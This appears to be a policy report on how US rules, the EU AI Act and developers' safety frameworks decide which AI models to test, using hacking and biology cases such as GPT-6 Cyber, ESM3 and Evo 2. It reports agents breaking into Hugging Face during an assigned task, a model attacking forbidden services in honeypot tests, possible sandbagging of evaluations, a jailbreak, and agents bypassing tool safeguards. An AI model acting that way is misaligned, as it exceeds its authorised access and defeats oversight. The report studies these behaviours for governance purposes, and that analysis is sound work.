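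Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, says that outsiders cannot tell which models the framework covers. The reading of section 3 above is therefore somewhat provisional. The agencies could have added a condition about size or breadth to the framework, which would exclude a specialised hacking model. The Congressional Research Service identifies three ways the scheme could leave gaps: the criteria may be narrow, major developers may decline to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find the risks.

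It makes sense to keep the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could make its model underperform, and detailed hacking tasks might help attackers. Neither reason applies to stating which kinds of model the framework covers. The EU publishes its threshold and its reasoning but no test questions.

The Federation of American Scientists is more concerned about who checks the government's work. If the same official sets the standard and decides which models meet it, no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. A separate proposal would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology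 (NIST) publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

Five Democratic senators raised a related complaint in August. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) calls the standards for judging a model's national security risk opaque. *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) asks what public process and standards officials use to decide that a model is risky enough to restrict, and what legal powers they intend to rely on.

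The senators had in mind a case involving Anthropic. In their account, quoted by CyberScoop, the administration had ordered the company to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees in the United States. The government first cited an undisclosed security concern and later described it as a narrow "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not immediately tell which users were foreign nationals, so it had to disable both models.

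That episode makes the word "voluntary" less reassuring to developers. Section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing, but it leaves the government's powers under other laws intact. A company deciding whether to submit a model might reasonably worry about what officials could do with the results. The reported concern was also about a hole in the safeguards, and a benchmark of what a model can do would not necessarily show how easily an outsider can get it to do so.

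### Grading models by hazard

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal that lists no author or sponsor, would replace a single threshold with a scale of hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. The scale would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Department of Energy's national laboratories, and defence, intelligence and health agencies would define the levels, test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months.

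This approach is modelled on the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Both depend on how much harm a facility could cause, not on how many different things it does. A laboratory that studies one lethal virus needs more protection than one that studies a hundred harmless bacteria. Applied to AI, the same logic would give a specialised pathogen model a higher level than a chatbot that can do many more things but none of them well enough to be dangerous.

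*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* would also place federal examiners inside companies, as regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants. They would have full access to facilities and models, and would check safeguards during development. AI for high-risk military and intelligence missions would need documented risk assessments and independent testing before deployment. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks could face civil penalties.

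The examiners, however, would go only to companies "developing the most advanced AI models", and the proposal does not explain what makes a model advanced. If it means large and general, a small company with a dangerous specialised model could fall under a strict hazard level with no examiner on site to check that it complied. The proposal also does not describe how officials would choose which models to test. They can't grade a model on the scale until someone has tested it, and they can't test every model, so they would first need a cheap way to select them.

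### What each trigger misses

The table shows how the rules would apply to five imaginary models, assuming that the developer takes part in the federal scheme, that the unpublished framework adds no further conditions, and that the hazard scale applies to every developer. For the 2023 order, it uses only the temporary compute thresholds.

| Model | SB 53 | Order 14409 | Order 14110 (revoked) | Hazard scale |
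|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert hacking model, 10²⁴ FLOP, no other abilities | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | High level |
| DNA model that could help design a pathogen, 10²⁴ FLOP | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | High level |
| General model, 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, expert at hacking | Not covered | Covered | Not covered | High level |
| General model, 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, poor at hacking | Covered | Not covered | Covered | Depends on its other abilities |
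| Transcriber trained from scratch | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Low level |

SB 53 excludes the hacking model and the DNA model because they are narrow, and changing the compute threshold would not cover them while the breadth conditions remain. The general model in the third row is excluded only because its compute is below the threshold, so lowering the threshold would cover it.

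Order 14409 covers both hacking models but not the DNA model, because nobody told the agencies to test for biological abilities. It also does not cover the large general model, whatever that model may be able to do apart from hacking. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who broadly supports the order, noticed this limitation within days. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that Banks wanted any voluntary testing to consider AI that improves itself without human help, and that he saw the order as a blueprint for addressing national security risks beyond hacking.

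Adding abilities one at a time would work for dangers that people have already thought of. The agencies could write benchmarks for biology and self-improvement, and the order's structure would hardly need to change. The hazard scale starts with a longer list, but a model with a harmful ability outside its three categories would still receive a low grade, which its developer could cite as evidence that the model was safe.

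Lists of this sort can become outdated quickly. Ziosi and colleagues observe that in the year after California passed SB 53, hypothetical risks became documented concerns, as models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without permission. The law could cover those cases because hacking was already on California's list, but the next unexpected risk may not be on any list.

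Breadth is the better trigger for catching unexpected dangers, because it covers a model before anyone knows what is wrong with it. But the trigger only determines which models fall under the law. If the law addresses only weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes and loss of control, as California's SB 53 does, a developer can comply fully without looking for anything else. Finding an unlisted danger takes open-ended testing, and SB 53 lets the developer decide how much of that to do.

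## How developers decide what to test

Because SB 53 leaves the choice of tests to developers, companies' own policies determine much of what happens before a release. Anthropic published the first of these policies, known as frontier safety frameworks, in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and traces the laws in California, New York and the EU partly to these frameworks.

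This kind of safety framework lists a few severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold for each. If a model reaches a threshold, the company is supposed to have stronger safeguards. The breadth of a model's capabilities can affect whether the company decides to compare it with the thresholds at all, though breadth should hardly matter to the comparison itself, since the thresholds concern particular dangerous capabilities.

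### Which models the frameworks cover

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which also applies to Google DeepMind, explicitly makes breadth a condition for coverage. Since April 2026, its glossary has defined covered models as those that "display significant generality", can perform a wide range of distinctive tasks and have high-impact capabilities. This wording is close to the definitions in the EU's AI Act and SB 53. A covered model's general abilities must also be near or above those of Google's other models.

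A model that only designs proteins would therefore fall outside the framework, even if it could design a dangerous toxin. However, Google says it "may" run a preliminary check on models that are not at the frontier to see whether they need a full assessment. It also has other safety practices, so a model outside the framework could still be tested.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) applies regardless of how broad a model's capabilities are. Every three to six months, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models. The report also covers models that only staff use, if they could pose significantly greater risks than earlier models through automated research or misalignment (pursuing goals the developer did not intend). Anthropic mostly sells general-purpose models, so it has probably had little need for a rule about narrow ones.

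The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already addresses the risk. The thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A specialised pathogen model could be covered as easily as a chatbot. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists releases for which the company published its findings. They include general models such as GPT-4o, but also Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, and deep research, an agent that writes research reports.

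OpenAI's second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), does depend on breadth. It covers frontier models as California defines them and general-purpose models with systemic risk as the EU defines them. A narrow hacking model could fall outside this framework but inside the older one. OpenAI (2026) calls the older framework the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. However, OpenAI can rewrite its own rules much more easily than it can change a statute. In August, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company was preparing another version.

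### What sets off a full round of tests

Anthropic used to rely partly on compute to decide when to test. Under its October 2024 policy, it made a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in *effective compute* or after six months of accumulated improvements from post-training (the further training that follows the main run). Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra hardware. If a developer doubles its training compute and its new algorithms need half as much compute for the same result, effective compute rises fourfold (2 × 2).

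The time limit was meant to account for improvements that don't take much compute. Anthropic originally set it at three months, but found that this pushed teams to run frequent tests when they could have been making the tests better.

Anthropic's current policy sets no numerical threshold for publishing a new risk analysis. Between Risk Reports, the company publishes one when it publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. This standard works well enough for a general model that has improved at everything, but it is harder to apply to a model that is much better at biology than its predecessors and worse at most other things.

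Hacking is also an awkward case because the policy's four capability thresholds don't include cyberattacks. Two cover chemical and biological weapons, and the other two cover misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research. A model that had improved only at hacking might therefore not need a separate analysis. Anthropic does restrict hacking in other ways, such as through a verification programme with three levels of access (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

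Google makes a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. The assessment consists mainly of "early warning evaluations", which test the model on specific threat scenarios. Testers try to give the model suitable tools and extra computing time, since attackers may do the same. They also set an alert threshold somewhat below each critical capability level, so that a model that crosses the threshold between assessments is less likely to reach the critical level unnoticed.

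For later versions of the model, Google starts with a less intensive comparison of the model's origin, size, types of input and output, and scores on general benchmarks. It repeats the full assessment only if the new version has meaningful new abilities or is materially better, and if the change could undermine the reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable. Google treats versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mostly from the same main training run, so it would normally start with the comparison for a hacking variant.

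General benchmarks are a poor way to screen a specialised variant, because its hacking ability could rise sharply while its average score on science, mathematics and languages stayed the same or fell. Google can also run light versions of the early warning tests at this stage. The framework makes these tests optional, but they seem essential for specialised variants.

OpenAI starts with automated tests that can keep pace with frequent releases, then checks the results with "deep dives", such as red-teaming by experts. A change in how people can use a model may also require new reports, such as when OpenAI publishes the model's weights (its trained parameters) or lets customers fine-tune it. This is sensible because customers with the weights can remove safeguards and add abilities, even though OpenAI has not changed the model itself.

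The table applies the three frameworks to some imaginary releases. The verdicts are inferences from the wording, and each company might decide differently.

| Release | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-design model trained from scratch | Covered if it could plausibly reach the biology threshold | Covered by the next Risk Report | Outside the definition, though Google may check it |
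| Hacking variant of a general model | Covered, unless an existing safeguards report fits it | Covered by the next Risk Report, but a separate analysis is uncertain | A new version of the general model |
| Cheaper version of a model already tested | Covered if it brings a risk that existing safeguards do not address | Probably grouped with the larger model in the next report | Probably a comparison first |
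| Transcriber trained from scratch | Not covered | Covered, if one reads "all publicly deployed models" literally | Not covered |

All these triggers depend heavily on the company's own judgement. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, describes the latest version of the framework as an improvement but criticises its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability. Anthropic intends to make outside review of its Risk Reports normal practice, but has committed to it only in certain cases. These include when the trust that helps oversee the company asks for a review, and when a report covers a model that has reached the threshold for automated AI research and omits information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

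### Before release, and before staff use

A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company has access to it, so testing only before public release can be too late. Riley recounts that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while working on a task OpenAI had given them.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before it moves from staff use to release. The emphasis changes from stage to stage:

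- **Research:** OpenAI tries to contain the model. Frontier training runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.
- **Internal deployment:** it tests the model for misalignment and monitors it closely.
- **External deployment:** it adds protection against misuse by customers and against misaligned behaviour on a large scale.

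These stages depend on who can use the model and what it can access, so a specialised hacking agent would need containment during research as much as a general one would.

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, OpenAI argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI aspires to make this documentation a *safety case*, a structured argument about the risks, backed by evidence, but admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

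The other two companies also have rules for internal use, but those rules are less uniform. Google's framework lets staff use a model that has reached a threshold for misuse before the company has finished its deployment safeguards. Staff must wait for the safeguards before using the model for some high-risk purposes if it has also reached a threshold for automated research or misalignment. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis once it decides that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of those kinds, so staff may be using the model before the analysis appears.

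### The EU's lighter treatment of similar models

The EU's Code of Practice has a more specific way to reduce testing for models with systemic risk. It lets a provider do less for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference is typically a model that has been through the Code's full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The provider makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, and the new model has to meet three conditions:

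- The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
- On relevant lightweight benchmarks, the model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from negligible differences.
- There are no known differences in the models' design, abilities, tendencies, access to tools or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk.

The provider must also know the reference model well. The Code assumes that providers know their own models well enough, but a provider will rarely know enough about a competitor's.

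If the new model qualifies, the provider can skip the independent external evaluation that the Code would otherwise expect for that risk. It also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to the model after release to assess that risk. The provider must still assess the risk itself and justify the omission in its report to the AI Office. Skipping the outside work could save a substantial amount of experts' time, which is among the scarcest resources in testing.

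This rule suits cheaper versions of a model that a company has already tested. The cheaper versions still need the comparison, because a lower price doesn't guarantee less danger. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model Sol and two cheaper models, Terra and Luna. OpenAI treated all three as "High" risk for both cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and adapted its safeguards to each model's abilities. If Luna scored no higher than Sol on the relevant benchmarks and met the other conditions, a second external evaluation would probably add little.

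A specialised variant could need a new external evaluation for one risk but not for another. If fine-tuning made a model better at hacking but not at biology, the provider would need a new evaluation for cyberattacks and might be able to skip the one for biological weapons. Nobody would have to decide whether the variant was narrow. This seems a better way to save effort than reducing every test because a product is labelled specialised. But lightweight benchmarks can miss a difference, especially if fine-tuning has made the model more willing to answer harmful questions without making it more knowledgeable.

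The Code has nothing comparable for a specialised model trained from scratch, because the systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models.

### AlphaFold 3, a model for one field

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 on 8 May 2024. It predicts the structures that proteins form with each other and with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. The first version of Google's framework appeared nine days later, too late to cover AlphaFold 3. The current version probably wouldn't cover a successor either, because a model that only predicts molecular structures hardly displays "significant generality".

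The published tests of AlphaFold 3 mainly measured accuracy. Its developers compared the model's predictions with structures that other scientists had determined by experiment. These tests don't show how much the model would help someone trying to modify a toxin.

AlphaFold's developers relied on consultation to look for dangers. They said they had spoken to more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry about what successive models could do and what the risks were. This is a reasonable approach when no standard test exists, but outsiders can't repeat it or check the result as they could with a benchmark.

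At first, scientists could use AlphaFold 3 only through a free website for non-commercial research, with a daily cap on predictions and a limited set of small molecules. Many objected that they could not check or build on the work without the code. In November 2024, Google DeepMind released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request. Isomorphic uses the technology to develop drugs, so the original limits protected its business whether or not they also reduced the risk of misuse.

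### GPT-6 Cyber, a variant of a general model

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra, on 5 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the model as trained to find and confirm exploitable software flaws while staying within limits that researchers set.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Cyber partly as it would test a general model. The company's framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model at the Critical level, given suitable tools and access, can find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. Astra was the first model to receive this rating, and Riley reports that GPT-6 Cyber also received it, despite being labelled a specialised model.

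It also had a test designed for its job, ExploitGym Honeypot, which gives the model a difficult hacking task with other services around it that are deliberately easy to break into. Attacking any of those services counts as a violation, because a hired security researcher must not attack systems the client has not authorised. The test draws on the Hugging Face break-in.

Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked a forbidden service in 0.07% of runs. The previous model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did so in 5.51%, nearly 80 times as often. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations by GPT-6 Cyber, but the true rate may not be zero. For example, zero violations in 10,000 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.03%.

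Irregular, an outside AI security laboratory, also tested the model. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most hacking tasks, but Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges. Even so, an early search of the Firefox browser found 81 previously unknown flaws that its maker, Mozilla, rated as high severity.

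If the two models are comparable, Astra's earlier tests are good evidence about the variant's hacking ability but weaker evidence about its behaviour, which the extra training was meant to change. Because the variant is built on a general model, a careful tester would also repeat the tests for biological weapons. Training a model to find software flaws probably does not remove its knowledge of pathogens.

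Access is much more restricted than for an ordinary chatbot. Riley reports that the first users were a select group of approved customers who do offensive-style security work, such as attacking a client's systems to test their defences. By default, requests from these customers' own software to the model must come from approved networks. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*, attributes the small initial release to concern that the model could supercharge cyberattacks in the wrong hands. OpenAI planned to extend access within weeks to all approved customers who do offensive-style security work.

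## Narrow tools with dangerous abilities: the case of biology

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of a general model, so OpenAI already had tests for much of what it could do. But developers of *biological AI models* often train a model from scratch, mainly on biological data such as protein or DNA sequences. Such a model can't write an essay or hold a conversation. Smith, Rose and colleagues, in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, describe such tools as "narrow but highly capable" and warn that they could help with several steps in developing a biological weapon.

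In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU acknowledged that narrow AI could be dangerous when they signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in Britain. The declaration is mostly about general-purpose models, but its description of frontier AI also includes "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm". It gives no test for recognising such a system. The EU then adopted an AI Act whose systemic-risk duties apply only to general-purpose models, which can exclude specialised models such as ESM3, a protein model.

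### What ESM3 does

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. ESM3, a model the company EvolutionaryScale announced in June 2024, works with a protein's amino acid sequence, shape and function together. Its developers trained it by hiding parts of all three and having it fill in the gaps. A scientist can enter what they know about a protein, or what they want from it, and the model proposes the rest.

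EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* describes a harmless demonstration in which the company used the model to design new versions of the protein that makes some jellyfish glow. The company made 96 of the designs in the laboratory, and one glowed faintly, although it was unlike any protein in nature. Starting from that one, the model produced 96 more designs. The best was about as bright as the natural protein but shared only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein, and finding it took only two rounds of laboratory work.

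ESM3 comes in three sizes. Hayes, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model*, give the training compute for each:

| Parameters | Training compute | Compared with the EU's 10²³ FLOP line | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 billion | At most 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP | About 1/37 | Free download for non-commercial use |
| 7.7 billion | 2.47 × 10²² FLOP | About 1/4 | Through the company's online service |
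| 98.5 billion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP | About 11 times | Through the company's online service |

Only the largest version of ESM3 exceeds the compute threshold in the European Commission's rule of thumb. It still doesn't meet the rule's other condition, on the type of output, because it generates protein sequences. It also used only about a tenth of the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold for systemic risk.

### The case for covering ESM3

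Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, think the EU should apply its strictest model rules to ESM3. Their argument has five premises:

1. **ESM3 could make a biological attack easier.** They divide an attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly help with four.
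2. **Help with several steps adds up,** even if none of the steps disappears.
3. **Lawmakers meant to cover this danger.** Recital 110 of the Act mentions lower barriers to weapons development, and the criteria for designating a model list biological sequences as a type of input or output.
4. **ESM3 can count as general-purpose.** Other software can build on it, and it has more than the billion parameters mentioned in recital 98. It can also generate sequences, predict shapes, find a sequence to fit a shape, label functions and refine designs.
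5. **The Commission can designate a general-purpose model below 10²⁵ FLOP** if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Commission should designate ESM3, though they accept that the model appears to escape meaningful regulation under the current guidelines.

The premise about several steps is easiest to see with some arithmetic. If the steps are independent and an attacker must succeed at all of them, the chance of success is the product of the seven separate chances:

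*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₇

If a tool raises four of those chances by a fifth each, *P* rises by a factor of 1.2⁴, or about 2.1. But if an attacker has almost no chance of getting the right materials or a laboratory, *P* stays close to zero even when doubled. Qureshi and colleagues acknowledge that their chain combines these practical obstacles into a single step, and that their ratings are subjective judgements based on ESM3's documentation, which no measurements confirm.

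Their paper contains a mistake that weakens the case. It gives 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP as the compute for the smallest version, whereas Hayes and colleagues give that figure for the largest. The analysis focuses on the smallest version because an attacker could download it, but that version is far below the compute threshold. The version above the threshold is available only through a service with safety filters.

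The point about recital 98 still holds despite this mistake. The small version has more than a billion parameters, and its developers trained it by self-supervision on a large amount of data, so it meets nearly all of the recital's criteria. A court might find this argument fairly persuasive, because a recital is part of the Act, while the guidelines are only the Commission's interpretation.

### Two ways to include it

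*Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law* (Hopkins, 2025) proposes two ways for the EU's AI Office to cover models like ESM3 without changing the AI Act.

One option is to read "language" broadly. The largest ESM3 model arranges amino acids into meaningful sequences much as a chatbot arranges words, and the Commission's criterion doesn't require the language to be human. If protein sequences count, the model meets both parts of the criterion.

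This reading fits poorly with the Commission's reasons for choosing language, which concern text and speech. It also has no obvious limit. A chess program writes its moves in a notation with strict rules, so this reading could include it, yet the Commission names chess programs as an example of what is not covered.

Even if proteins counted as a language, EvolutionaryScale could claim the same exception as the maker of a transcription model, and the question would again be whether ESM3 is general.

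The other option is to address that question directly, using the guidelines' exception for models that don't meet the criterion but are still general. Hopkins argues that ESM3 stores a vast amount of biological knowledge and reasons across sequence, shape and function, which resembles what the Commission values in language models. Hopkins also thinks that biological models should count as general if other models can use their output, for the same reason that image generators count: their flexible output serves many tasks.

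This option is the better of the two because it applies the test in the Act's definition. It could also cover the small downloadable version of ESM3, which would fall below the compute threshold however one defines language. Its obvious weakness is that all of ESM3's tasks are about proteins. On Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's five-level scale, ESM3 would probably be at G.2, the level for a family of closely related tasks. The Commission also excludes models that are competent only at modelling physical systems, and a protein is a physical system.

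Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish general criteria for biology. Deciding model by model could lead to uneven treatment, and a developer might never bring its model to the office's attention. Some critics fear for beneficial research, and Hopkins replies that only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties and that the Act exempts academic work. But Hopkins also says that the research exemption does not cover commercial models such as the largest ESM3.

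Both options have a more basic problem, because evidence that a model could help build a weapon shows that it is dangerous, not that it is general. If the Commission stretched "general-purpose" to include dangerous protein models, the term would probably cover harmless ones too, and their developers would have documentation duties for no good reason.

Qureshi and colleagues also discuss an amendment that would let the Commission designate a model as a systemic risk whether or not it is general-purpose. This would take longer than new guidelines, but it fits the problem better. They also suggest adding biological models to the EU's export controls on dual-use goods, though this would not stop someone already inside the EU from misusing them.

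### A drug-discovery model in reverse

How much this matters depends on whether narrow models are dangerous. The best-known evidence comes from chemistry. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company, used a model called MegaSyn to propose molecules for new drugs. The model normally gave lower scores to molecules that were likely to be toxic. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and Invernizzi, 2022) describes an experiment in which the company's researchers reversed that part of the scoring, so that molecules likely to be toxic scored higher.

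Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the model produced 40,000 molecules in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included the nerve agent VX, other known chemical weapons and many new substances the software predicted to be toxic. King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) reports that the project started as a thought experiment.

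Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of AI in cancer research, points out that the experiment showed how easily someone could redirect the model, but not whether the new molecules were as poisonous as predicted. Making a nerve agent also takes materials and skills that software does not supply.

The experiment also complicates decisions about how much to test. The model designed small molecules both before and after the reversal, so a measure of its breadth would have given the same result both times. So would a test of how well it did its intended job. A tester could have found the problem only by asking what the same skill could do with the opposite goal.

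### The Global Risk Index

Estimating how common dangerous tools are takes more than a single experiment. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe published a Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) explains the method. The researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories, such as protein engineering and vaccine design, and picked 57 at the frontier for closer study. They scored each of these on its potential for misuse, maturity and availability.

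RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* summarises the results:

- **Red:** 13 tools (23%) were of high concern. Several could, for instance, predict mutations that might help a pandemic pathogen evade immunity.
- **Amber:** 15 tools (26%) warranted a follow-up, case by case.
- **No immediate action:** this leaves 29 tools (51%).

More than 60% of the 13 red tools were open source, according to Zakaria, so at least eight can probably no longer be withdrawn. The developers of the 57 tools were spread across 24 countries.

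The researchers chose the 57 tools for being at the frontier, so the index does not show that a quarter of all biological tools are dangerous. The 13 red tools are only about 1% of the 1,131 that the search found. A red rating is a reason to examine a tool more closely, not proof that someone could build a weapon with it.

GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that the usual red-teaming approach may be neither safe nor practical for biological tools. A tester can check a chatbot's answer about a known pathogen against the literature, but the only full test of a newly designed virus would be to make it. GovAI suggests that governments start with regular reviews of published evidence about what existing tools can do. RAND is building something similar, a continuously updated observatory, and a calculator that developers can use to assess their own tools. RAND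 says the calculator will not work as a safety certificate.

### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Developers can also try to make a model safer by choosing its training data. Evo 2 was trained on DNA from across the living world, but its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals, plants and fungi. As a result, the released model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses. However, anyone can download Evo 2 and train it further, including on the viruses that were left out.

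Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion held up. They measured what a 7-billion-parameter version could predict about viruses before and after further training on viral data.

The exclusion was only partly effective. After training on some viruses, the model soon became good at predicting the sequences of a closely related species that the researchers had held back. It did much worse when they held back more distant groups, improving somewhat in one case and hardly at all in another.

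Wei and colleagues also compared the model's predictions about mutations with laboratory measurements. The average correlation rose from 0.03 to 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. That was close to the result for ESM2, an older protein model whose developers had not removed these viruses. Some of the information seems to have been in Evo 2 before any further training.

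A correlation of 0.16 is still weak, and Wei and colleagues say their findings do not show a real-world threat. They tested one model, and their data on how deadly viruses are came only from influenza A. The model trained without the exclusion was weak at the same task, so the experiment can't show how well an exclusion would hold in a much better model.

The Evo 2 results do show that testing the released version of a downloadable model can mislead the tester, although the evidence is strongest for close relatives of the viruses someone then trains it on. A test of Evo 2 as released would have suggested that the data exclusion worked. EvolutionaryScale took a similar precaution with the small version of ESM3, removing data related to viruses from the training set, according to its *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. That precaution is a reason not to treat the download as an obvious danger,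 but relying on it alone would be unwise after the Evo 2 results.

### How serious the risk is now

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review of the research, covers both chatbots that provide information and biological tools that help design something new. It finds that the studies were early-stage, often speculative, and limited in methods and transparency. On the available evidence, neither kind of AI posed an immediate risk.

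The review predates Evo 2, the risk index and most work on AI agents in biology, but more recent evidence does not suggest a sudden leap in the tools themselves. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described progress in biological tools as "steady, incremental" in its spring 2026 survey.

The sceptics disagree with the risk index less than they seem to. The index rates what a tool can do and how easily people can get it. The sceptics want to know whether anyone could use the tool to carry out an attack, which also takes skilled people, materials and a laboratory. A tool can deserve careful testing even if it poses no immediate risk, particularly when its developer is about to publish it and can't take it back. But the sceptics are right that nobody has measured how much these tools would help a real attacker, and that may not change for some time because the most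 direct experiments would be too dangerous.

### Why compute is a poor guide

Within one family of models, compute gives some indication of capability. Hayes and colleagues found that the larger versions of ESM3 solved harder design problems than the smaller ones. Other things being equal, a regulator could reasonably expect the version with 98.5 billion parameters to need more testing than the one with 1.4 billion.

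Compute is much less useful for comparing the risks of different kinds of biological models. Those risks depend heavily on what data a model was trained on and what it predicts. A small model trained on how mutations change one dangerous virus could be a bigger worry than a huge one trained on plant enzymes. Zakaria notes that developers can build many of these tools with modest computing resources and open data. GovAI leaves open whether compute tracks risk in biological tools at all, and warns that a compute threshold could miss some high-risk ones.

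MegaSyn is an extreme case. At ten trillion operations per second, probably faster than the 2015 Mac could run, six hours would come to about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, or about 1/460,000 of 10²³. This estimate leaves out the model's earlier training, but it shows roughly how little computing the dangerous part took.

Even the special threshold of 10²³ operations for biology in the 2023 US order would have covered only the largest ESM3 model. A threshold low enough to cover a model like MegaSyn would also cover an enormous number of ordinary scientific programs.

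### Tools in a chain

Testing models one at a time can miss what several models do together. Hopkins observes that biological models combine well, since one model's output is often exactly the input another model takes.

Suppose a scientist wants an enzyme that breaks down plastic. One model proposes designs, of which 1 in 1,000 works. The laboratory can test 96, so the chance that at least one works is about 9% (1 − 0.999⁹⁶). A second model can't design anything, but it predicts which designs are likely to be stable. If it discards enough bad designs that 1 in 20 of the rest works, testing 96 of those raises the chance to over 99% (1 − 0.95⁹⁶).

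The design model is nearly always wrong, and the other model only sorts, so a tester who assessed them separately would have little reason to expect that together they almost guarantee success. The numbers are invented, but the same reasoning applies to a harmful goal.

The chain can extend beyond AI models. The Belfer Center at Harvard attributes the risk to a combination of advanced AI, biological data and biotechnology manufacturing, each useful by itself. It considers lower barriers for inexperienced people the most immediate problem, and AI-assisted design of pathogens the most serious long-term one.

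### General agents that operate narrow tools

Until recently, these tools were hard to use, which gave some protection. A user had to choose the right tool, prepare its input, often write some code and then interpret technical output. General-purpose agents can increasingly do this work.

*Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a July issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, says that agents may let people with less training use existing biological tools. Agents may also increase the severity of possible harm by helping experts design and improve things that would otherwise be impractical. To help less-trained users, the general model doesn't need to know any new biology, only to operate the specialised tool competently. The Forum cites a June 2026 RAND study in which agents could already select and run several biological tools at a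 basic level.

Agents could also undermine developers' built-in precautions. The Forum warns that agents might help someone restore an ability that had been filtered out of a tool, or reproduce a restricted tool from published papers and open code. Safeguards inside a single tool are unlikely to be enough, because an agent may ignore, bypass or disable them.

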